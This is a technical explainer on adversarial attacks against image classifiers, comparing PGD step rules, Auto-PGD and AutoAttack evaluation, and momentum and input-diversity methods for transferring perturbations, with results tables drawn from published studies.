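In sets of 20 PGD runs on the same picture, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. A larger test used five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. For each picture and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attack, although the losses were much lower on the resistant ones.

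The runs ended at several different peaks. These end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the box seems to contain many different perturbations that are about equally harmful.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the picture, will find much better peaks than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD will resist all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. They acknowledge that much higher, isolated peaks could exist, but argue that first-order methods would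 have trouble finding them.

### Training on PGD pictures

Training a network on perturbed pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM, is called adversarial training. Danskin's theorem justifies it by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient with respect to the weights at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The conditions don't strictly hold, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

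Earlier training on one-step noise had made networks seem more robust than they were. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step noise, its accuracy on one-step noise of 16 levels rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against repeated steps towards the least likely label, its accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also trained on repeated steps but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

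Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step training had weakened the attack instead of making the network robust. On the trained network, a single step reached only 7% of the loss that repeated steps reached, down from 19%. The gradients were larger on average, but the loss had become sharply curved around each clean picture, so the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions. Adding a random start to the single step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two signed steps from the clean picture raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

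Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD instead, with a larger network than usual. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. They chose signed steps because these make the step size easier to choose. They ran PGD once per picture in each pass through the data, since the next pass would bring a new random start. The table gives the accuracy of three networks of the same design.

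| Training pictures | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM pictures classified them more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its noise, and the noise is so predictable that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. PGD fooled the FGSM-trained network on every picture.

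The network trained on PGD lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy and had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was 46.8% against a PGD attack using a different loss, taken from Carlini and Wagner, which fits the conjecture. These figures are from 2017, and later networks have improved on them.

### What clustered losses cannot exclude

The 100,000 restarts show that a single run of PGD is usually representative for the pictures and networks in the experiment. They also limit how common better peaks could be. If a share p of random starts led to a higher peak, all 100,000 would miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100,000. Rarer peaks remain possible, since in 3,072 dimensions even a region half as wide as the box in every direction takes up only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the box's volume.

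For small networks, a solver can either find a perturbation in the box that changes the label or prove that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this by writing each ReLU unit as a set of linear conditions with an on–off variable. The table gives their results for four MNIST networks of one design, each trained for its own budget by a method that lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The last column is the share of vulnerable pictures that PGD missed, excluding those the network got wrong without any perturbation.

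| Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

On a small network trained on PGD pictures, with a budget of 0.1, PGD missed about 12%. It was most likely to miss a picture whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the box. These results mean that robust accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on the true figure, and sometimes a loose one. This matters more to someone who wants to show that a network is safe than to an attacker, who only needs a perturbation that works. The results don't refute the conjecture, though, because the solver is not a first-order method.

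How closely the final losses cluster also depends on the network. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined networks trained with penalties on their logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes probabilities. For some pictures, the final losses over 10,000 restarts spread widely, and only a good starting point led to a wrong label. One MNIST network was 70.6% accurate against one run of PGD with the usual settings. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts to 5.0%. The same attacks reduced the accuracy of a network trained on PGD pictures only from 95.2% to 88.0%. The penalties had mostly made the loss harder to increase with gradient steps, much as one-step training had.

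A levelled-off loss curve is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 pictures for each of several small networks. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from each of three random starts, and counted a picture as robust only if the network classified it correctly all three times. With a budget of 8 levels, these are the same 20 steps of 2 levels that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017.

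## Signed versus raw gradients

For a single step, the sign of the gradient is the best choice under a linear estimate of the loss. This argument is much weaker for repeated steps, because the budget ε limits only the total perturbation and pixel values do not have to move equally far in each step. An attacker could instead add α · g, the raw gradient times a constant, and clip the result to stay within the budget. Pixel values with large gradients would then move further than the rest.

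Taking the sign also changes the step's direction. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the cosine of the angle between the signed step and the gradient as ‖g‖₁/(√n · ‖g‖₂), where g is the gradient and n is the number of pixel values. For two pixel values with gradient (0.5, 0.1), the angle is 33.7 degrees. In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured an average cosine of 0.64 on 1,000 photographs, or an angle of about 50 degrees. By the linear estimate, a raw gradient step of the same L2 length would increase the loss by over one and a half times as much.

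### Practical reasons for the sign

The only reason Mądry and colleagues give for adding the sign is that it "makes the choice of the step size simpler". With a signed step, the step size α is in pixel units. On handwritten digits they took 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel value can move a total of 0.4, enough to reach the budget of 0.3 from the clean image. The length of a raw step depends on the size of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies every raw step by 1,000 but leaves signed steps unchanged.

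The scale of the gradient also varies from picture to picture. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score is 0.1 in size. At a probability of 0.9999, it is 0.0001, so raw steps would be a thousand times shorter, other things being equal. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023; a different group from the Yang and colleagues who protect photographs) searched for the best step size for each kind of attack. They tried seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε for signed steps, and values from 1 to 30,000 for raw steps.

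This is a good reason to normalise the gradient, but dividing it by its L2 norm would do that too. The reason to use the sign in particular is that some pixel values have very small gradients. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient entries can be as small as 10⁻⁹, and a raw step large enough to move those values would push the others far outside the budget. A signed step moves them all by α. Signed steps also fill most of the budget within a few iterations.

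*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives much the same reasons, but objects that for an image with only two pixel values, the sign allows only eight directions, four of which require a gradient entry of exactly zero. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports the wider criticism that the sign discards the gradient's magnitudes. A very small entry may be mostly noise, but the signed step moves that pixel value as far as the one with the largest entry.

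### Raw steps and a hidden perturbation

Yang and colleagues compared signed PGD with two attacks that use raw gradients. The first simply removes the sign from PGD. The second, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation h that may exceed the budget:

h ← h + α · g, where g is the gradient at x + clip(h).

The network only ever receives the clipped version, and the attack outputs clip(h) at the end.

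Suppose the budget is eight levels and three raw updates to one pixel value are +20, +3 and −5. If the attack clips the perturbation after each update, it goes to 8, stays at 8 and falls to 3, so the last update removes more than half of the perturbation even though the first was four times as large. If the attack instead keeps an unclipped running total and clips only the copy it applies to the image, the total goes to 20, 23 and 18, and the perturbation stays at 8. This method reacts more slowly when the best direction really has changed, because the total takes several more steps to come back within the budget.

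When h starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of all the gradients so far. Wherever h exceeds ε in magnitude, the final clipping sets the output to ε times the sign of that sum. This happens for most pixel values, even though RGD uses raw gradients in its updates.

The main comparison used a ResNet-18 image classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack, and the share of perturbation entries at the budget limit.

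| Step | Accuracy, signed PGD | Accuracy, raw PGD | Accuracy, RGD | At limit, signed PGD | At limit, raw PGD | At limit, RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 43.84% | 44.98% | 43.40% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

After seven steps, signed steps do 1.35 percentage points better than plain raw steps, and RGD does 0.31 points better than signed steps. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so these gaps are about 135 and 31 images.

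Signed PGD started from a random point, while raw PGD and RGD started from the clean picture, because each attack lowered accuracy most from that start. The choice of start hardly affects the final result. When signed PGD also started from the clean picture, accuracy fell to 43.27%, compared with 44.49% for raw PGD and 42.88% for RGD. The first row of the table is harder to interpret, because one signed step from a random point, unlike FGSM, leaves many entries short of the limit. The step sizes were also the best found in a search, so an attacker who guessed a step size would probably do worse with raw gradients than the results in the table.

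### Do larger moves explain the advantage?

Yang and colleagues attribute the success of the sign to larger changes in the perturbation, which push more pixel values to the limit. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss L:

L_new − L_old ≤ (1/√2) · |w₁|ᵀ |W₂| |Δ| · (√L_new + √L_old).

Here w₁ and W₂ hold the network's weights, Δ is the change in the clipped perturbation, and the bars denote the absolute value of every entry. The theorem is correct but doesn't establish the explanation, because it only bounds the gain from above. A large move that lowers the loss also satisfies the inequality. The theorem does show that a very small move can't produce a large gain.

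Their measurements also count against the explanation. The table gives the average distance a pixel value moved per step, converted to brightness levels.

| Step | Signed PGD | Raw PGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

From the fourth step on, raw PGD moved pixel values the most but was the weakest attack, while RGD moved them the least and was the strongest. RGD also had fewer entries at the limit than signed PGD, so filling the budget doesn't fully explain an attack's strength either. Yang and colleagues say that raw PGD did not converge stably. The clipping example suggests that this happens because a pixel value with a large gradient can jump back and forth across much of the box, while one with a small gradient barely moves.

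### When signed descent should win

Research on training gives a more careful account of when signs help. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) compares signed and ordinary gradient descent on functions with unrestricted inputs. The comparison depends on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how each gradient entry changes with each input. Its diagonal entries describe how each input affects its own gradient entry, and the others describe interactions between inputs. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure how sharply the function curves along its principal directions.

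Each method has a guaranteed improvement per step. For ordinary descent it is ‖g‖₂²/(2L₂), where L₂ is the largest curvature in any direction. For signed descent, with steps scaled by the L1 norm of the gradient, it is ‖g‖₁²/(2L_∞), where L_∞ measures curvature for steps limited in the L-infinity norm. The ratio of the signed guarantee to the ordinary one is

R = φ · nL₂/L_∞, with φ = ‖g‖₁²/(n‖g‖₂²).

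The density φ ranges from 1/n, when only one gradient entry is nonzero, to 1, when all entries have the same magnitude. Signed descent does well when the gradient is dense and L_∞ is much smaller than nL₂. Balles and colleagues show that L_∞ tends to be small when the Hessian is concentrated on its diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is far above the average eigenvalue.

The function ½(100x² + y²) illustrates both conditions. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so L₂ is 100 and L_∞ is 101. R is therefore φ × 200/101, or almost 2 for a dense gradient. Ordinary descent has to take steps short enough for the steep x direction, so it makes slow progress in y. Rotating the function by 45 degrees leaves L₂ at 100 but raises L_∞ to 200, so R equals φ and never exceeds 1. The rotation makes no difference to ordinary descent, but signed descent depends on the function's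 long and short directions lining up with the individual inputs.

Balles and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial quadratic functions, running each method for 100 steps. They also tested the link with Adam, whose update can be written as the sign of an averaged gradient times a damping factor for each weight. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, with these factors either shuffled among the weights or replaced with their average. Both variants performed very similarly to the original, so most of Adam's behaviour seems to come from the sign.

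One of these conditions seems to hold for PGD. The density φ is the square of the cosine that Zhang and colleagues measured, so their average of 0.64 implies a density of about 0.4, far above the minimum of 1/n. The other conditions are less certain. The evidence for a few dominant eigenvalues and a fairly diagonal Hessian comes from the weights of networks in training. Neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters and may interact strongly, which would make the Hessian less diagonal. PGD also confines its changes to a box, where most values finish at a limit, and it usually takes a few equal steps. The theory makes the sign a reasonable choice for attacks, but it doesn't show that the sign is the best one.

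### Steps that keep some of the magnitude

The simplest alternative to a signed step is to scale the raw gradient to the same L2 length. Cheng and colleagues compared the two using ten steps of 1.6 levels and a budget of 16. Both attacks succeeded on every picture against Inception v3, the network that supplied the gradients. The scaled gradient transferred better to Inception v4, a related network, with a success rate of 41.9% compared with 29.4% for signed steps. Choosing the scale by experiment raised the rate to 48.7%. The advantage almost disappeared when the attack accumulated gradients over several steps, because the accumulated gradients were so large that most pixel values were clipped.

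Yang and colleagues found the reverse for plain raw gradients. They computed perturbations of 8/255 in ten steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121. The success rate was 54.5% for signed PGD, 24.3% for raw PGD and 59.4% for RGD. The two studies used different networks and budgets, but they also scaled the gradients differently. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each gradient, whereas Yang and colleagues multiplied all of them by one constant, which leaves confidently classified pictures with very short steps. Normalising would probably fix much of the raw gradient's poor performance.

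Zhang and colleagues keep the sign but multiply it by a weight. Their staircase method sorts the gradient entries by size and divides them into K equal groups, with weights rising from 1/K to 2 − 1/K. With four groups, the weights are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, which average 1, so the typical step stays the same length. With 64 groups, the average cosine with the gradient rose from 0.64 to 0.84.

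The tests used targeted attacks with a budget of 16 levels and 20 steps. On ordinary networks with white-box access, plain signed steps succeeded almost every time. On three networks built to resist attack, the staircase method raised average white-box success from 10.1% to 19.9%. Transfer success on an unseen ordinary network rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. When the attack also resized the picture at random before computing each gradient, it rose from 10.5% to 21.4%.

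Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the sorting. They take the logarithm of each entry's size, subtract the average of these logarithms over the picture, divide by their standard deviation, squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 2 and restore the sign. A gradient of (0.8, 0.00000001) becomes (1.46, 0.54), while the sign function gives (1, 1). The method preserves the order of the entries better than their proportions. With only two positive entries of different sizes, the larger always becomes 1.46 and the smaller 0.54, so (0.8, 0.7) also becomes (1.46, 0.54).

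When attacks made on Inception v3 were tried on Inception v4, rescaling alone raised their success rate from 21.7% to 31.4%. White-box success was 100% with or without rescaling. Han and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 44.3% to 82.0%, but that result combines rescaling with averaging each gradient over 12 extra points near the picture, which takes 13 gradients per step instead of one. In a direct comparison, rescaling and the staircase performed about equally well.

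All three experiments used a signed step equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. A pixel value then reaches its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, while the weighted methods let values with large gradients reach it sooner. This difference may explain some of the improvement, and a larger signed step would have been a useful control.

### Frank–Wolfe steps

The Frank–Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, needs no projection. It finds the point v in the allowed set that is best according to the linear estimate, then moves part of the way towards it:

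δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

The average of two points inside the budget is also inside it, so the result needs no clipping. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that a single step with γ = 1 is FGSM. Later steps move the image back towards the original, which tends to reduce the distortion.

Under an L-infinity budget, v is ε · sign(g), a corner of the box. Each entry of δ is therefore a weighted average of past signs, and a value whose gradient keeps changing sign settles inside its limits. Like PGD, the basic method ignores gradient magnitudes. A version with momentum averages the raw gradients before taking the sign, so larger gradients count for more.

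*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports that the Frank-Wolfe method beats PGD, but its comparisons use an L1 budget, for which the best point puts the whole budget on one pixel value. With a total change of 64 levels on CIFAR-10, ten steps of the method altered fewer than three values on average and reduced a network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD reduced it to 94.19%. Spreading such a small total over thousands of values has almost no effect, so the result has little bearing on budgets that limit each pixel separately.

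### How the gap changes with the number of steps

Taking the sign of the gradient makes the most difference when steps are few and the budget is large. Yang and colleagues ran seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of robust network and budget. Signed PGD beat raw PGD in 15 of them, by as much as 4.9 percentage points at a budget of 16 levels. RGD equalled or beat signed PGD in all 19, but never by more than 1.2 points. At a budget of four levels on the ResNet-18, the three attacks had similar results.

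With more steps, the choice between signed PGD and RGD matters less. At a budget of 16 levels, RGD's lead over signed PGD narrowed between 5 and 20 steps, while raw PGD remained behind. Yang and colleagues also used RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step signed attack that adjusts its own step size. The change lowered final accuracy on 11 networks by between 0 and 0.33 points. This tests RGD only as a way to start the attack, since the other 98 steps were still signed.

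The reported benefits for adversarial training are much larger. A network trained on five-step RGD images had a robust accuracy of 44.7%, against 29.3% for one trained on signed PGD, though clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.4%. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 50.0% in 2017 with seven signed steps and a wider network, so poor settings for the signed attack may explain part of the difference. RGD's gain shrank to 3.9 points when the RGD paper also used a wider network, with ten steps.

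In a white-box attack of 20 steps or more, signed steps do almost as well as the best raw-gradient method and are much easier to set up. Keeping the magnitudes helps more when the attack is transferred to other models. There, stretching, weighting or rescaling the gradient often raised the success rate by around ten percentage points, even though white-box success was already 100%.

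## Step size, momentum and transfer to other models

Signed steps don't get shorter near a peak. In the earlier example, where the loss changes by 6δ − δ² and peaks at δ = 3, steps of 2 therefore kept δ alternating between 2 and 4. Adding a quarter of the raw gradient instead would move δ to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, and it would settle at 3 because the gradient shrinks on the way. A signed step of 1 from either 2 or 4 would also reach the peak, where the gradient is zero.

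### Stopping when the attack repeats itself

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues use this behaviour to save computation. When the picture, the network and the step size are fixed, PGD's next step depends only on the current perturbation. If a run returns to an earlier perturbation, it will therefore repeat every step since then. If nothing in that loop fooled the network, no later step will, and the attack can stop. To detect a repeat, the program only has to store a short code for each perturbation and compare each new code with the earlier ones.

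On one CIFAR-10 network, a run entered a loop after 845 steps, alternating between two perturbations. The signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so roughly 15% of the pixel values reversed direction at every step while the rest stayed at their limits. Doldo and colleagues saw loops only on the surface of the box. This run is consistent with that, because a perturbation is on the surface if at least one of its entries is at the budget.

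The experiments covered 12 networks trained to resist attack, with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step size of a quarter of the noise budget. Stopping each run once it began to loop gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running every step. It removed about 90% or more of the steps on eight networks (96% at best) and a little over 40% on two. On the remaining two, both for CIFAR-100, it removed less than 2%, because most runs never looped within the 1,000 steps.

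Attacks that succeed usually do so long before any loop forms. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and steps of one level, the median image took three steps. Several popular attack libraries did not check for success, so they ran all the remaining steps.

### Auto-PGD

Another approach is to change the step size during the run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with very long steps and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps. The attack then works as follows:

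1. Set the step size to 2ε, the full width of the box.
2. Take an ordinary signed step with projection from the current point x to a proposed point z.
3. Move to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev), where x_prev is the previous point, and project again. The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous movement.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
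6. After halving, go back to the best point and continue from there.
7. At the end, return the best point, which may not be the last one.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch allows the attack to explore the box, and the later checkpoints allow it to refine the result. With a budget of eight levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and could fall to one sixteenth of a level.

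For the pixel value with its peak at 3, the first three updates take δ to 8, −2 and 3. The third update lands exactly on the peak by luck, and momentum then carries δ to 4.25. But Auto-PGD has saved δ = 3 and will return to it when it halves the step size.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, covering three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks, but the margin was small. Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, while PGD with momentum and steps of a quarter of the budget reduced it to 54.84%.

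Changing the loss made a larger difference. A defence can make the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanish just by multiplying the network's scores by a constant. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The new loss is −2/4 = −0.5 for scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct label first, and it is the same for scores of 50, 30 and 10. Cross-entropy would give almost no gradient for the second set. With the new loss, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 54.00% to 48.53%, a drop more than six times as large as the one from the adaptive step size.

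### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of the new loss to push the image toward each of nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding the gradients does not stop it. A network passes the test on an image only if all four attacks fail.

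The combination matters because a single attack can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network was 89.48% accurate against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% accurate against Auto-PGD with the new loss. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarial training was much more reliable. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 44.04% accurate against AutoAttack, a little below the 45.8% they had measured with 20 signed steps in 2017.

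Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is stronger than PGD with a fixed step. They ran both attacks for up to 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR networks, with cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255. The fixed step gave lower robust accuracy on five of the networks, by 7 to 12 points on four of them. On the remaining three of the seven, the two results were within 1.3 points of each other.

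Those four large gaps are doubtful. One of them comes from a network that Croce and Hein had also tested, with the same budget and loss. Their Auto-PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 61.74% in 100 steps, whereas Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% for Auto-PGD with 500 steps. The fixed step reduced it to 62.02%, close to Croce and Hein's result. The gap probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD. Together, the two studies suggest that a fixed step of a quarter of the budget is nearly as strong as Auto-PGD when both use the same loss.

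The fixed step is weaker than the full set of attacks. On CIFAR-100, it overestimated robust accuracy by up to seven points compared with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and it lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, and classified 93.68% of clean pictures correctly. Its training used 300 million additional synthetic pictures. The second-placed network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a version of Auto-PGD adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which remains much harder, RobustBench's best network had a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

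### Momentum and unseen networks

These tests all give the attacker access to the target network. When the noise has to transfer from a surrogate network, a better search on the surrogate hardly helps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested noise of up to eight levels, computed on a ResNet-34, against Inception v3. BIM, PGD, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack each fooled the surrogate at least 98.7% of the time, but their transfer rates were only 20.5% to 20.8%. Adding momentum to BIM raised its transfer rate to 36.8%.

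This momentum differs from Auto-PGD's, which carries over part of the last movement. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, accumulate the gradients themselves and take the sign of the total. Their method, MI-FGSM, repeats two updates:

v ← μv + g/‖g‖₁

δ ← δ + α · sign(v)

Here v is the running total, which starts at zero, g is the gradient at the current picture, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps an unusually large one from dominating the total. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so no pixel value can change by more than the budget.

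Suppose that after this division, one pixel value's gradient entries over four steps are in the proportions 3, −1, 2 and −1. BIM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up all four times.

Dong and colleagues describe FGSM as underfitting the surrogate model because it relies on a single linear estimate. They describe BIM as overfitting the surrogate because it follows each new gradient greedily and can end at a local maximum of the loss that exists only for that model. They argue that momentum steadies the direction of the updates and moves the attack past such maxima.

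One can think of each gradient as the sum of a part that many networks share and a part specific to the surrogate at that point. If the specific part varies independently from step to step, then when the gradients from k steps are added up, the shared part of the total grows in proportion to k and the specific part only in proportion to √k. Successive gradients are not independent, so the actual benefit of adding them up would be smaller. Dong and colleagues report results that fit this picture, but they did not test it directly.

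They computed noise on Inception v3 and measured how often it fooled that network and others. The network in the last row had also trained on images with noise computed on other networks, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues devised.

| Target network | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
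| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained to resist attack | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled BIM's success rate on the three ordinary unseen networks without lowering it on the surrogate. More than 92% of the attacks still failed on the resistant network.

Attacking several surrogates at once helps more against such networks. Dong and colleagues average the surrogates' logits and compute one gradient for the combined loss, which worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. Using MI-FGSM with a budget of eight levels, Tao and colleagues fooled a resistant Inception-ResNet v2 15.1% of the time with a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and 31.7% with three surrogates. One of the three was an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2, so part of the improvement may come from its similarity to the target.

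### Changing the picture before each gradient

Overfitting to a surrogate resembles overfitting in training, where a common remedy is to vary the training pictures. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applies the same idea to attacks. Before computing a gradient, the attack randomly resizes and pads the picture, so the noise has to work at slightly different sizes and positions. The translation-invariant method instead averages the gradient over many shifted copies of the picture. Because a small shift in the picture mostly just shifts the gradient, the attack can approximate this average with less computation by blurring a single gradient. Tao and colleagues' 2025 tests, again with noise from a ResNet-34, included both methods. Swin-T is a transformer, so its design is quite different from the ResNet-34's.

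| Method | Inception v3 | Inception v3, with momentum | Swin-T | Swin-T, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 20.6% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 26.0% |
| Translation-invariant | 23.4% | 34.1% | 16.8% | 23.5% |
| Input diversity | 35.6% | 54.9% | 21.4% | 35.9% |

Random resizing and momentum combine well. Blurring the gradient helps plain BIM a little but slightly weakens the attack with momentum on both networks.

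### Why longer runs can transfer worse

More steps can reduce transfer. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, computed noise on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels and tested it on Inception v3. BIM's success rate fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at 20. MI-FGSM also got worse with more steps.

They blame the sign function. Taking the sign of a gradient entry divides it by its own size, so the multiplier grows as the gradient shrinks near a peak. They instead divide each entry of the running total by the largest size that entry has had so far, so the multiplier for each pixel value can fall during the attack but never rise. For example, an entry that once reached 4 and has now fallen to 1 moves its pixel value by a quarter of a full step.

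With this change, MI-FGSM's success at ten steps rose from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, an older design. It also stayed more effective as the number of steps grew. But the modified attack also used a larger basic step size, two to four times the budget divided by the number of steps, and its success rose with that size before levelling off. The comparison leaves out ordinary MI-FGSM with equally long steps, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the decreasing multiplier.

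Tao and colleagues also prove that the repaired method converges. Over T steps, the loss at the average of all its points approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes that the loss is concave throughout the box, curving downwards like a single hill. They argue that this is reasonable because the box is small, but Mądry and colleagues found separate peaks inside such boxes with dips between them, which a concave function cannot have. The proof also uses a basic step size that shrinks with each step, whereas the experiments keep it constant and use the last point instead of the average.

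Even without these gaps, convergence on the surrogate would not guarantee transfer. Auto-PGD shortens its steps to settle closer to a peak, but in the 2025 tests it transferred no better than BIM. It should have transferred better if failure to converge caused the drop. In the 2026 tests, AutoAttack fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.5% of pictures but Inception v3 on 13.9%, while BIM fooled Inception v3 on 18.5%.

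Overfitting explains this pattern better. After ten steps, BIM still fooled the surrogate, the network that supplied the gradients, 99.7% of the time, so the search was working on that network. In their supplementary material, Tao and colleagues plot the loss on the surrogate and on an unseen network, and describe the behaviour of BIM and MI-FGSM as overfitting. Their fix may help because it keeps some of the gradient's magnitudes, as do the rescaling methods that improved transfer in earlier studies.

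The size of the perturbation may contribute too. BIM's step size in these tests is the budget divided by the number of steps, so a two-step run moves each value by 8 levels at a time and a 20-step run by 0.8. Suppose each step independently has a three-in-four chance of moving a value in its eventual best direction. The typical change (the root mean square) would then be 12.6 levels after two steps and 8.6 after 20, because opposite moves cancel more evenly over more steps. If Tao and colleagues ran the attack afresh for each number of steps, some of the fall could come from weaker noise. Running both attacks with the same step size, or scaling the results to the same L2 norm, would separate this effect from overfitting.

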